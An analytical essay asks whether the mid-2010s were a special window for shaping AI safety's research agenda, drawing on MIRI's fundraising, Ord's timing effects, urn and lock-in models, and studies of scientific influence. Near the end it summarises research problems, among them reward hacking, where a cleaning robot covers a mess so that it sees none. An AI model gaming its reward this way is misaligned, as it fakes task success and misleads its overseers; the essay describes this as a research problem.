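# Is now a special time to shape the research agenda of AI safety?

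## What the claim of a special window says

AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, including systems more capable than today's. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Since the mid-2010s, some people in the field have held that it is in a window, a limited period in which work has much more effect than the same work would have later. They hope to influence the field's research agenda, meaning the stated list of problems that a group or field considers worth working on, along with the methods it favours. If they are right, a handful of researchers in 2015 could choose the problems that hundreds of later researchers would spend their careers on. A person can believe that AI is very dangerous and still think they are wrong, because the danger alone doesn't determine when work has the most effect.

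One of the first agendas came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that did mathematical work on the safety of smarter-than-human AI. MIRI announced it in December 2014, in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), under the title *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. In a revised version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explained how they had chosen their problems. Each problem had to be uncrowded and tractable, meaning that someone could make progress on it immediately. It had to help with building aligned systems in particular, since plenty of people were already working on intelligent systems in general. It also had to be one that nobody could safely hand over to a machine. These tests excluded a good deal, including program verification (the mathematical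 proof that software meets its specification), which Soares and Fallenstein considered crucial but left out because a vibrant community was already studying it. The remaining problems were mostly in the theory of idealised agents, such as how a system should learn about a world that it is itself a part of, or how it should reason about a successor more intelligent than itself.

### A field of a dozen people

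The field such an agenda might steer was tiny in the mid-2010s. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put total spending in 2014 at $1.75 million, almost all at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. It estimated $3.3 million for 2015 and about $6.6 million across more than 50 organisations for 2016. The count covers only groups that said they were working on the risk from machine superintelligence, and the figures for companies are rough guesses, but nobody disputes the order of magnitude. MIRI had three researchers when Soares (2015) listed its achievements of the previous year in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*. At the end of 2015, Andrew Critch estimated in *MIRI needs funding to scale with other AI safety programs* that fewer than a dozen people in the world worked on safety full time.

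The field was also changing fast. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run nonprofit, brought the small safety groups together with leading AI researchers at a conference in Puerto Rico. Elon Musk then gave FLI $10 million for research grants, and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, added $1.2 million. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) reported over 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million in total. FLI's first awards totaled about $7 million.

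Nobody had settled what these applicants should study. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), FLI's priorities document, set out a second agenda, far wider than MIRI's. It had first circulated with an open letter after the conference. FLI's call for proposals ranged from verification and computer security to liability law and the future of the labour market, and GiveWell found it "very broad, and open to multiple possible interpretations". Academic journals offered little guidance either. According to MIRI's *Assessing our past and potential impact* (2015), reviewers had more than once rejected its papers, saying that the results were interesting but the AI motivation was too strange. MIRI had published its seven agenda papers itself, mainly so that people at the Puerto Rico conference could read and cite them in time. By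 Soares's account, this did help set the agenda, as FLI's priorities document drew heavily on MIRI's work.

### "Why Now Matters"

The clearest early statement of the window claim is *Why Now Matters*, a short essay that MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, published on 20 July 2015. People often asked him whether a donation now was worth more than one later, and he answered with an emphatic yes: "I would very likely take $10M today over $20M in five years."

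One of Soares's two reasons was that large funders were probably about to arrive. The US National Science Foundation seemed likely to start paying for safety research, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, already had some money from the Pentagon's research agency for work on value alignment. Soares admitted that public money might never come, or might go to the wrong places, as he thought had happened with nanotechnology. But his best guess was that funding would be much easier to find in five years.

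The other reason was that there was "relatively little consensus" on how to approach long-term safety, so researchers working in 2015 could help set the field's direction. Soares feared that the interest Musk and Bostrom had generated would shift to short-term projects, such as safer drones and driverless cars. If MIRI began expanding in 2018 instead of 2015, it might already have missed several big opportunities, and a delay of five or ten years would leave it far fewer chances to shape the "methodology and research agenda" of the new field.

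The number repays some arithmetic. Let r be the yearly rate at which money for this purpose loses value through delay. Someone who is indifferent between $10 million now and $20 million in five years has a rate that satisfies

10 × (1 + r)^5 = 20, so r = 2^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 0.149.

Soares preferred the smaller sum now, so his discount rate was at least 14.9% a year. For a donor who agreed with him, holding the money back would have made sense only if it could earn at least that much every year for five years.

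Much of the 14.9% a year may have nothing to do with how fast the window was closing. Some of it may reflect the chance that big funders would arrive. If an extra dollar in 2020 would do as much good as a dollar in 2015 without them, and none with them, an even chance of their arrival would be enough to justify Soares's preference, even if nobody could shape the field. Some may also reflect diminishing returns. Ten million dollars was about eight times MIRI's revenue for 2014, and an organisation of that size could hardly have used a second ten million as well as the first. If, purely for illustration, what it achieves grows with the square root of its money, $20 million does about 1.4 times as much as $10 million, and the implied rate falls to about 7% a year. Soares did not say how much each consideration contributed to his preference, so the figure reflects his confidence but is weak evidence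 of how fast the field was becoming harder to shape.

The essay was also a fundraising text. It ended with an appeal for donations and belonged to a series of posts written for a campaign that raised $631,957 from 263 donors. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) called it the organisation's most successful fundraiser so far; it passed the first two of its five targets. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but the person estimating the value of early money was also asking for it, and sceptical donors had few sources for a second opinion. MIRI acknowledged that starting early gave it a chance of more impact in a less crowded space but left outsiders with fewer authorities to consult on whether its agenda was on the right track. It suggested that those who wanted detailed independent assessments wait a bit for the academic community to respond, though by the essay's argument the window would be closing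 in the meantime.

Critch made a companion argument in December of the same year. MIRI (2015) reprinted parts of it for its winter fundraiser and introduced him as a new member of its research team, so he too had a stake. He worried that the new money could do harm if MIRI did not grow along with it. He observed that most academics decide what to study before they apply for a grant, then fit their plans to the programme's wording. He thought this freedom was valuable for science as a whole but a bad fit for safety. If the money paid for research that was going to happen anyway, he feared, AI safety could become a passing fad.

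More than a list of problems, Critch wanted to preserve the habit of taking a proposed safety solution and looking for the way it breaks. This is a different skill from solving a safety problem that someone else has pointed out. Security experts practise it routinely, but Critch saw almost nobody in machine learning applying it to AI safety. He feared that the world was about to copy MIRI's best impression from 2014 of what was important, without the self-critical method that had produced it. Soares's essay expressed the worry that MIRI's ideas would have too little influence, whereas Critch worried, in part, that a rough draft of them would have too much.

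### Five premises

Neither man laid the argument out step by step. Rebuilt as premises, it comes to this:

1. The direction of the field is still open.
2. Early choices last.
3. Researchers can do useful work before the systems in question exist.
4. Later effort cannot make up for the absence of early effort.
5. The people who would set the agenda have a good one.

To conclude that work on the agenda now is worth much more than the same work later, a person has to accept all five claims to some degree. Some of the claims are better supported than others.

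It is hard to deny that the field was open in 2015, when it had a dozen full-time researchers, two very different agendas and many grant applications. But someone who makes the same argument in another year has to show again that the field is open.

Soares mostly took it for granted that early choices last. He wrote that MIRI's projects could "make a big difference years down the line", but did not describe the mechanism. He needed one, because if three researchers can change a field's direction in one year, three others can presumably change it back a few years later, unless something has made the first change hard to reverse. In other sciences, that can happen through textbooks, doctoral students who go on to teach what they learned, and grant programmes with a fixed vocabulary. This is called path dependence, the tendency of early events to fix later outcomes because each step makes a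 similar next step more likely. GiveWell, which had no stake in MIRI's fundraising, thought it only possible that shaping the field would have consequences decades later. Critch wrote that in 2015 his colleagues in machine learning agreed with the same arguments about safety that they had squinted at two years earlier. Opinion that can change so much in two years is easy to influence, but for the same reason the influence may not last.

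The premise that early work can be useful matters to the claim of a special window because an agenda without results attracts few followers. Soares valued MIRI's open problems partly as a way to draw mathematicians and computer scientists into the subject. As a precedent for safety work done long in advance, MIRI (2014) pointed to covert channels, which are ways a computer system can leak information through something not designed for communication. Researchers studied them successfully decades before anyone saw one used in the wild, but MIRI did not know whether early work on general AI would be similarly productive. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that without working designs for smarter-than-human systems, most of the work of aligning them would be difficult if not impossible to begin, and they confined themselves to questions that almost any sufficiently advanced system would raise. One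 reader, commenting on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, doubted even this narrower approach. He thought that safety and capability would have to develop together, and that a prototype, however primitive, was immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

Whether later effort can make up for missing early effort is a separate question from whether early choices last. A bad agenda might persist for decades while a richer and larger field worked around it. A field might also forget its first agenda and still suffer from a late start, if some result takes many steps that must be done in order. GiveWell's main doubt was that the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades off, so other people might do the most important work once the risks became "more imminent and comprehensible". That would make the early efforts redundant or comparatively inefficient. Critch's position was milder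 than his tone, since he expected some of the newcomers to start looking for new problems on their own within five years. He did not want to lose "5 years of lead time". How much such a delay matters depends on how long the field has before it needs the answers.

The remaining premise, that the agenda is good, is the only one that can reverse the conclusion. If early choices last, so do early mistakes, and people with a poor agenda then have a reason to hold back during the window. Soares based his case on MIRI having "a developed research agenda already in hand" and years of thought behind it. Outsiders were less sure. Tristan Tager, a mathematics student, asked what MIRI would do that Google would not, and complained that its papers lacked peer review. Maxwell Fritz, a quantitative trader, said he had no idea whether MIRI's people were the right ones for the job. Open Philanthropy later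 gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about its research, and said that it and others had found MIRI's impact hard to assess. Soares's most ambitious funding target, $6 million, included a hedge. It would have paid for a second team to approach alignment from another angle, because he said the current agenda was not the only approach available.

### Three claims that sound the same

The window claim is separate from the claim that advanced AI will come soon, though people often confuse them. MIRI distinguished the two. It wrote in *MIRI's 2015 Winter Fundraiser* (2015) that smarter-than-human AI "may be 50+ years away", and Soares and Fallenstein expected their results to help whether it took ten years or a hundred. In *When AI Accelerates AI*, a post from the summer of 2015, MIRI complained that readers mistake the idea that AI progress may speed up sharply for the idea that advanced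 AI is imminent. It noted that some reasons to expect a speedup suggest the goal is further off than most researchers think. MIRI also admitted in the post that starting earlier brings a larger risk of misdirected effort. An argument about when advanced AI will arrive therefore does not by itself show that there is a window. For example, a survey showing that experts expect AI within ten years has no bearing on whether a research community will stick to its first list of problems.

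The claim of a special window differs from the claim that object-level work is urgent, meaning work on the safety problem itself rather than recruiting, fundraising or choosing priorities. The blogger Scott Alexander argued for starting early in *No Time Like The Present For AI Safety Work*, which readers discussed in an *SSC Discussion* thread. People who agree with him want theorems and experiments now because the answers will take a long time to find, while people who believe in the window want them at least partly to influence what others do next. The philosopher Toby Ord calls work that changes the direction of later work "course setting", and much of it involves no research.

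The broadest of the three claims is that this is the most important century, the one in which humanity's long-run future is decided. Philosophers dispute it. It also concerns a whole century, while Soares's essay was about the difference between 2015 and 2018, so it could be true even if no particular three years were decisive.

Some invented histories, all of them looking forward from 2015, show that each claim can be true while the other three are false.

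Suppose that advanced AI arrives in 2130 and that its technical problems take twenty years to solve, so nobody has to start on them before 2110. Suppose also that researchers in 2015 already have a sound agenda and a few good early results. They write the first textbook and train the first professors. Every later department inherits their choice of problems, and no newcomer manages to change it. In this case there is a special window for shaping the agenda around 2015, even though AI is not near, the technical work could have waited most of a century, and the decisive century is the next one.

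If AI arrived in 2025, it would have come soon. But if it were a useful and fairly ordinary technology, easy to control by methods that engineers had agreed on long before, there would be nothing left to shape, no urgent problem to solve, and no reason to consider the century more important than others.

In another scenario, AI arrives in 2130 and everyone already agrees on the one theorem that safety requires. The proof takes 110 years because each step depends on the one before. Object-level work is then extremely urgent in 2015, even though AI is more than a century away and there is no choice of agenda left to influence.

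In a final scenario, AI arrives in 2080 and determines everything that follows. Before then, the safety field throws out its agenda every ten years, and the designs of the 2070s make all the older theory useless. This century would be the most important in history, but nothing a safety researcher did in 2015 would have made any difference to it.

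## Five ways timing changes the value of research

A year before Soares made his case for early money, Toby Ord asked more generally, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), when an hour of work against existential risk (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster) does the most good. He found that it depends on how someone spends the hour. Of the five effects he described, nearsightedness makes later work more valuable, while course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth can all make earlier work more valuable.

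### The reason to wait

Ord uses "nearsightedness" to mean that the further off a problem is, the less we know about what will help. He imagines a woman who considers AI the largest existential risk and spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may later learn that AI was not the biggest risk, that she worked on the wrong part of it, that mainstream AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway, or that regulation mattered more than research. Nobody could blame her for not knowing these things in advance, but Ord thinks she relied on luck more than she had to, because she could have done the same work later with a better idea of what was needed.

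The effect is strong when the problem is distant and the work is specific, but weak for what Ord calls general purpose resources, such as money, political influence and supporters, because these can be directed to whatever turns out to matter. Soares and Fallenstein dealt with it by choosing problems that did not depend on a particular system's design.

Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was something like 25 to 35 years away. He based this on a Future of Humanity Institute survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate of when there would be a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among the "Top 100" AI researchers in the survey, the median was 2050. Ord also thought there might well be more existential risk in the 22nd century than in the 21st.

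Over that distance, Ord considered it quite plausible that specific research done now would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. This sounds extreme, but it doesn't take much pessimism to get there. He lists four ways in which early research can lose its value: it addresses the wrong risk, it addresses the right risk in the wrong way, someone else would have done it anyway, or later tools would have made it easier. If each of these independently removes 44% of the expected value, the researcher is left with

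0.56^4 ≈ 0.098,

or just under a tenth. Ord gives no separate figures for the four, so the tenth is a judgement and he presents it as one.

### Steering, learning and recruiting

Course setting, or changing the direction of later work, is most valuable early, because less work then goes in the wrong direction. Ord gives the example of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. If they were training many specialists in one particular risk when they should be training generalists, they would benefit from noticing early.

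Course setting is more valuable when more of a field's work is still to come. Suppose a field will put in 1,000 researcher-years before its deadline, and a better choice of problems would make each of them 5% more useful. That change adds the equivalent of 50 researcher-years if it happens at the start, but only five if it happens when 100 researcher-years are left. These gains assume that the new direction is better and that nobody else would soon have made the same change.

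Self-improvement means making a person or organisation better at what they do. A student who wants a university degree should generally get it early in her career, because she will have more years to use it. Ord also counts better time management, political influence and a more efficient organisation, and he gives particular weight to anything that makes an organisation or movement less likely to collapse. He includes only improvements that last and need little upkeep. A skill that someone has to relearn every two years gives no reason to start early.

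Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. The simplest way is to earn money and invest it. Ord notes that at a real return of a few percent a year, the money will buy twice as much labour in two or three decades. Recruiting can increase labour much faster, since some recruits will recruit others. Ord thought that a movement might grow by double-digit percentages each year and that an extra early hour of movement building "could very well produce a hundred extra hours" later.

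That hundredfold return takes a long time. If an hour of recruiting at first brings in one hour of someone else's work, and this then compounds at 20% a year, it takes about 25 years to reach a hundred hours. That is the low end of Ord's estimate of the time left. At 10% a year it takes 48 years, by which time the deadline has passed.

Growth also stops once a movement has reached the people who are easiest to interest. If a movement will spend most of its life after that point, Ord suggests treating its growth as a case of self-improvement, such as going from raising $10,000 a year to raising $1,000,000 a year and staying there. He also warns that rapid growth can change a movement's core values or make it more likely to fall apart.

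In 2009 Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give much of their income to effective charities. By the time of Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (2026), more than 10,000 people had joined. It is a good example of what growth can do, but many organisations never take off, and a founder looking back will naturally remember the one that did.

### Work that has to be done in order

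Serial depth is the number of research steps that people must do one after another. Ord compares it to building a skyscraper, where builders need the structure of one storey before starting the next. If safety research is like this, it may be impossible to make up for a late start with money.

Suppose that making some AI system safe requires five results, each of which takes two years and depends on the one before. The whole project takes ten years. A team that starts eight years before the deadline will have four results by then and will finish the fifth two years late. Hiring a thousand more researchers makes no difference, because they can work on only one result at a time.

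The harm from a late start depends largely on whether each stage has to take two years. If a bigger team could finish each stage in about 19 months, the five stages would fit into eight years and the late start would do no harm. Research projects presumably differ in how much a bigger team can speed them up, and this is hard to know beforehand.

Ord was less certain of serial depth than of the other effects. He accepted that nobody should save all research labour for the last possible year, and he mentioned *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book on why adding people to a software project often fails to speed it up. But the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most. He could not say how many years ahead safety research had to start, or whether the advantage of starting early outweighed the danger of working on the wrong problem. The economist Robin Hanson goes further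 and thinks total resources matter more than time.

Ord's dates also leave time to spare. With a deadline of 2040, a team could begin the ten-year project in 2030. Only a project with 26 years of unavoidable steps would have had to begin in 2014. However, the experts thought human-level AI was as likely as not to arrive by 2040, so a team that planned to finish that year had an even chance of being late. Owen Cotton-Barratt based his reply to Ord on this uncertainty about the date.

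### Choosing the problems or solving them

Ord estimated a tenfold loss from doing specific research too early, but he also thought it quite plausible that labour spent in 2014 on growth, or on course setting (pointing people in a better direction), "could produce ten times as much value". He does not say exactly what he is comparing this with. If both estimates are relative to an hour of direct research done close to the deadline, they imply that an hour of course setting in 2014 was worth a hundred times as much as an hour of specific research.

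These are guesses with no data behind them, but the gap is so large that the ranking would hold even if the guesses were far off. If Ord exaggerated both effects by a factor of three, course setting would still come out about eleven times ahead.

If Ord is right, there was a good case in 2014 for trying to shape the research agenda of AI safety, but a much weaker one for trying to carry it out. This only partly supports Soares, because a donor to MIRI was paying for both influence over the field and technical work. By Ord's reasoning, most of the technical work would have been better done later, unless it helped MIRI gain influence.

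It could well have helped, and Ord made exceptions for such cases. Some early research may be needed to find out whether a risk is credible, or which parts of it deserve attention. Other research may win enough academic respect to bring in mainstream scientists, who will then do far more than the first researchers could. And a movement that goes years without concrete results will struggle to raise money or keep its members. In all these cases, Ord says, the early research is worth doing because of its effects on course setting, self-improvement and growth. MIRI's work fits fairly well, since Soares valued it partly as a way to attract researchers and influence the new field.

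In 2014, a commenter on the essay argued for wider exceptions. The commenter wrote that people who do interesting research attract others who want to do it, whereas just talking about research attracts people who like to talk. The commenter added that concrete work teaches things that planning doesn't, that the movement might disband before the time for direct work arrives, and that a brilliant AI researcher may be a poor recruiter. The last point seems right to me for any field, and it limits what a general argument about timing can tell a particular person.

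Two of Ord's effects are also in tension. To set a good course, people need some idea of where to go, and nearsightedness means that they lack one. Ord's example avoids this problem, because moving from specialists to generalists makes sense precisely when nobody knows what lies ahead. A list of open problems in the theory of idealised agents is a much more specific bet. If the list is wrong, the people who persuaded the field to adopt it have wasted others' time as well as their own. Ord's argument therefore gives more support to looser kinds of agenda setting, such as keeping several approaches going or teaching the self-critical habits that Critch valued, than to committing the whole field early to a few problems.

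### With five years left

All of this assumed 25 to 35 years to go. If only five remain, most of the reasons for working on something other than the problem itself are no longer convincing. The table compares the two situations, using 30 years for the longer one. The growth rates are illustrative, and the first row ignores any plateau.

| | 30 years left | 5 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work from one recruited hour, growing 20% a year | 237 | 2.5 |
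| Value of $1 invested at 3% a year | $2.43 | $1.16 |
| Years in which to use a four-year degree | 26 | 1 |
| Two-year research stages that fit one after another | 15 | 2 |

Nearsightedness also weakens, because researchers can predict more about a system that is five years away than about a more distant one, so they gain less by waiting. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Ord agreed that work aimed at short timelines has special advantages, including being more concrete and more neglected. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a topic page on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, adds that only people alive now can deal with near-term risks, while later generations can help with later ones.

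Ord expected the best career advice to change over the decades: first movement building and course setting, then accumulating flexible resources, then specialist technical work. With five years left, people should go more or less straight to technical work. They have to start now and should prefer projects with one or two stages, since even a few steps that each depend on the last would use up the remaining time.

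Course setting keeps more of its value as the deadline approaches than the table might suggest, because its value depends on how much labour is still to come and only indirectly on the number of years. A dozen people working for 30 years put in 360 person-years, while a thousand people working for five years put in 5,000. Improving the direction of a large field shortly before the deadline could therefore be worth more than improving the direction of a tiny field long before it, though a large field is presumably harder to redirect.

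Ord expects more than five years to remain. *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies* includes a Forum comment describing an exercise he ran in 2017 with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute. The median of their eight median dates for artificial general intelligence was 2034, which was also his own. By March 2026 his median was 2038 for transformative AI, which he defined as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. The dates are not strictly comparable because the definitions differ, but they are all close to the 2040 of his original essay. The time left has shrunk mainly because twelve years have passed.

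Ord's 80% interval for the arrival of transformative AI runs from 3 years to 100, and he puts the chance of it arriving within five years at about 1 in 5. A project that needs five years to produce results therefore keeps roughly 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Ord thinks slow projects such as foundational research and founding new fields can still be worthwhile.

But Ord also gives a reason for direct work now that was missing from his 2014 essay: AI safety is probably more neglected today than it will be later, so an extra researcher achieves more. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. Another commenter made a similar argument in 2014, that people who work sooner in a growing field do a larger share of the total work. Doing a larger share is an advantage if early solutions arrive in time to matter and later ones might not, or if early solutions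 help the field grow. It isn't an advantage by itself, because whoever solves the easy problems first leaves the harder ones to everyone else.

### A poll on the past decade

On 15 January 2026, in reply to a thread by Toby Tremlett (2026), *Propose a debate topic*, Ord complained that effective altruists gave too little weight to long timelines. He wrote that preparing for AI to come early was a reasonable hedge, but that it had become "more of a full-on bet". The next day Tremlett, who works for the Forum, highlighted Ord's old essay, although he normally chooses posts from the last few weeks. He asked whether the movement had allocated its resources correctly since 2014, or should have put more into funding, power, general expertise and the size and cohesion of the community.

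To explore part of this, he polled readers on whether "over the last decade, we should have invested more in community growth" and done so "at the expense of research". *All of Toby Tremlett's Comments + Replies* shows no overall result and only one vote, from a reader called Mjreard, who agreed at 20%. Mjreard thought the movement lacked the talent and power needed for big problems and had repeatedly drained resources from projects that were good at producing growth. He was wary of being more confident because the decade had been a marked success.

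Another reader, Ulf Graf, thought more investment in community growth might have been worthwhile, perhaps in collaboration with the School for Moral Ambition, which encourages people to choose meaningful careers over highly paid ones. A third, Clara Torres Latorre, said she answered as she did largely because she thinks people who believe AI is close dominate the discussion more than their arguments warrant. Three comments are far too few to show what the Forum's readers believed.

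Even a full count would have been difficult to use as a test of Ord's argument, because someone who fully agreed with his essay could have voted against the statement. The statement covered the whole effective altruism movement, in which AI safety is one cause among several, and it compared growth with research of every kind. Ord distinguished between kinds of research. He wanted less early work on specific technical problems and more early work on priorities.

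## Whether early agendas fix the direction of a field

Ord's high estimate for course setting and Soares's appeal for early money both depend on a new direction lasting. One mechanism that could make it last is path dependence, which economists developed to explain things like the designs of typewriter keyboards and nuclear reactors. There is some evidence on how far it applies to scientists.

### Two balls in an urn

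The standard toy model of path dependence is an urn named after the mathematician George Pólya. Hand explains in *History Matters* how to run it on a spreadsheet. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and draws again. In a research field, red balls could represent researchers who study idealised agents, and blue balls those who experiment on existing systems. Each newcomer meets a random member of the field and takes up that person's kind of problem.

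If the first ball is red, the chance that the next one is red is 2/3. In general, after r draws of which k were red, the chance is (k + 1)/(r + 2). The share of red settles down as the urn fills. Every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so the expected share is 50%.

Now put in one extra red ball before the first draw. In this urn the expected share of red always equals the current share. With R red balls among N, the expected share after one more draw is

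[(R/N)(R + 1) + (1 − R/N)R] / (N + 1) = R/N.

Two red balls out of three therefore give red an expected final share of 66.7%. If the extra ball goes in after 100 draws instead, and the urn then holds 51 of each colour, red's expected share rises only to 52/103, or 50.5%. The early ball adds 16.7 percentage points, about 34 times the 0.49 points that the late ball adds.

On this argument, early work has more influence on a field only because it has less other work to compete with. AI safety has grown enough for the effect to be large. Critch counted fewer than a dozen full-time people at the end of 2015, while Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put the number at about 1,100. The two counts use different definitions, but if both are roughly right, one person has gone from about a twelfth of the field to about a thousandth.

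Even with the head start and an expected share of 66.7%, red ends up as the minority colour one time in four. Hand also gives a historical example with three colours, each representing a type of nuclear reactor. When power companies were choosing between the types, engineers already knew a lot about the light-water design from the US Navy's work on submarines, so he starts light water with four balls and its two rivals with one each. In ten simulated runs, light water led nine times, with between 47% and 81% of the market, and came last once, with 28%. In the study he cites, its real share over 31 years was about 70%. Hand chose the size of the head start arbitrarily, so the match with history means little, but the lost run shows that even a big early advantage can fail.

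### How a lead becomes permanent

Red and blue both survive in Pólya's urn, usually in large numbers. Lock-in requires a stronger advantage for the majority colour. In a second version of the urn, Hand makes the chance of drawing red rise faster than red's share. When two thirds of the balls are red, the next one has an 84% chance of being red instead of 67%. That urn soon fills almost entirely with one colour.

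The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how such a pull can arise even when everyone chooses sensibly. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models two technologies, A and B, that improve as more people adopt them. Half of the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose each adopter values their favourite 10 units more than the alternative, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds one unit to its value. At first, people choose their favourite. But once A is 11 adopters ahead, even those who naturally prefer B do better with A, so everyone picks A from then on.

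The lead moves like a random walk, and from a tie it takes 121 choices on average for one side to get 11 ahead. An extra adopter for A at a tie raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 12/22, or about 55%, whether the tie comes at the start or after 100 choices. Once B is 11 ahead, an extra adopter for A no longer affects the outcome. So in Arthur's model the opportunity to influence the outcome lasts as long as the contest is close and then disappears completely, whereas in the urn it shrinks steadily. Arthur points out that the winner may be the worse technology, and that small incentives may be unable to dislodge it.

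The opposite happens if a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it. The two technologies then share the market predictably, and early accidents have no lasting effect.

A popular research approach gains software, teachers, and reviewers who understand it. But a crowded topic also offers newcomers less, because the first people to arrive take the easy problems. The second effect is unusually strong in AI safety, because many people in the field deliberately look for work that others neglect, as Soares and Fallenstein did when they left out program verification. A decade later Michael Dickens, in a review of the field that the think tank Rethink Priorities commissioned, chose to study advocacy over technical research primarily because advocacy was much more neglected. People who choose work this way tend to fill the gaps that an early agenda leaves.

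Lock-in also depends on how hard it is to switch. *Path Dependence*, an overview of the economic literature, includes the cost of coordinating different agents among the conditions that can lock in a choice such as a railway gauge. A railway company that changes its gauge alone cuts itself off from its neighbours, whereas a researcher can change topics without others doing the same, though she loses some of her expertise and perhaps her grant. Early choices are therefore probably less permanent in research than on the railways.

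### Knowing too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody can yet tell what needs changing. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that change is slow and expensive. Research agendas face the same dilemma, because Ord's nearsightedness makes it hard to tell early on what an agenda should include, and path dependence makes the agenda hard to change later.

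The urn allows a rough comparison of the two halves. Suppose one colour represents the better approach, and someone adds a single ball of the colour they think is better. Their expected contribution is (2p − 1) times the effect of the ball, where p is the probability that they are right. Someone who waits for 100 draws and is then 95% sure contributes 0.9 × 0.49, or about 0.44 percentage points. Someone who acts at the start needs to be only 51.3% sure to make the same expected contribution. If the urn is a fair picture of the field, a founder with a slight hunch should act on it.

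But the urn model understates the influence of those who wait. It assumes that the later adviser still adds just one ball, although someone who has learned which approach works also has results to show, and good results can bring over many researchers at once. To match an early adviser who is 60% sure, the later one would have to bring in about eight people, which doesn't seem like many for a clear demonstration. Early mistakes also do more harm in the model. A founder who is right 45% of the time does 34 times as much damage as they would later.

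### How movements win and how leaders hold on

In July 2014, five months before MIRI announced its agenda, MIRI's executive director Luke Muehlhauser interviewed the sociologist Scott Frickel about what makes research movements succeed. *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) had defined such a movement as an organised collective effort to change a field, built around practices that most of the field finds contentious. *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014) lists the theory's four propositions. Movements are more likely to emerge when high-status people are unhappy with the main tendencies of their discipline. They do better when they can get money, jobs and prestige, and when their members have places to stay in contact with possible recruits. Their success also depends on presenting their ideas in terms of concerns that people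 in the field already have.

AI safety in 2015 fits the first three conditions quite well. Stuart Russell had the status, Musk provided money, and the Puerto Rico conference was a place to recruit. MIRI did badly on the fourth. When reviewers call a paper's results interesting but its motivation too strange, the paper has failed to connect with their concerns.

Frickel told Muehlhauser that ideas win when their champions build networks and alliances. On this view, new ideas are necessary but not sufficient. If so, Soares was right to think that organisation could influence the field. But the theory's propositions were a starting point drawn from a sample of cases, and Frickel said that case studies cannot establish general rules. According to the theory, movements also last only for finite periods. It describes how a movement gets established, but leaves open whether the movement's first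 list of problems survives.

The deaths of leading scientists provide better evidence on how long influence lasts. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used an algorithm that groups articles by content to find the small subfields each scientist had worked in, and compared these with similar subfields whose eminent scientists survived. If an eminent scientist had no influence on who works in a field, her death should change little apart from the loss of her own papers.

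After a star died, their collaborators published 20.7% less in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Within five years the newcomers had made up for the collaborators' decline. They mostly came from other fields, worked on the subfield's central questions, and drew on different and more recent literature. The number of their papers in the top 1% of all papers by citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter fell slightly, if at all.

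Azoulay and his co-authors found little sign that the stars had used money or editorial power to keep people out. Outsiders seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge a leader. After the star's death, collaborators could still deter them. Outsiders' output rose by 22% in loosely connected subfields but by only 7% in tightly connected ones, and the smaller increase was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Outsiders also appeared to hold back where the star's collaborators sat on the panels that award public grants, although that estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

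This supports the premise that early choices last, but only for a limited time. The median star died at 61, and newcomers arrived within a few years. A leader's influence on a subfield therefore lasted about a career, perhaps longer where her circle was close-knit. That is long enough to matter if advanced AI arrives within twenty years, since a researcher who was 35 in 2015 could still be in charge then, but not if it takes a century.

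Azoulay and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other disciplines, so they may not apply to AI. They expect change to be easier where people work alone or in small groups, and MIRI's pencil-and-paper mathematics is clearly work of that kind. They expect insiders to do better where research needs expensive equipment, and experiments on the largest AI models clearly need it. They also say that gatekeeping may help a young field, because shared assumptions let people build on each other's results. That is roughly what Soares hoped to provide.

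### Three agendas ten years on

The first agenda, MIRI's, consisted mainly of problems in the theory of idealised agents. It also covered systems that accept correction and systems that learn what people value. The second, from Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, appeared in 2015 and covered economics, law and ethics as well as computer science. It divided the computer science into verification, validity (whether a system's specification is what people want), security, and control.

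The third, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, came out in June 2016. Its six authors, among them Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano, worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They described five problems that could lead a machine learning system to cause an accident, using a cleaning robot as the example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to (negative side effects), or cover up a mess so that it sees none (reward hacking). People may be unable to check everything it does (scalable oversight). It may try something dangerous while learning, such as putting a wet mop in a socket (safe exploration). It may also meet conditions unlike those in its training (distributional shift).

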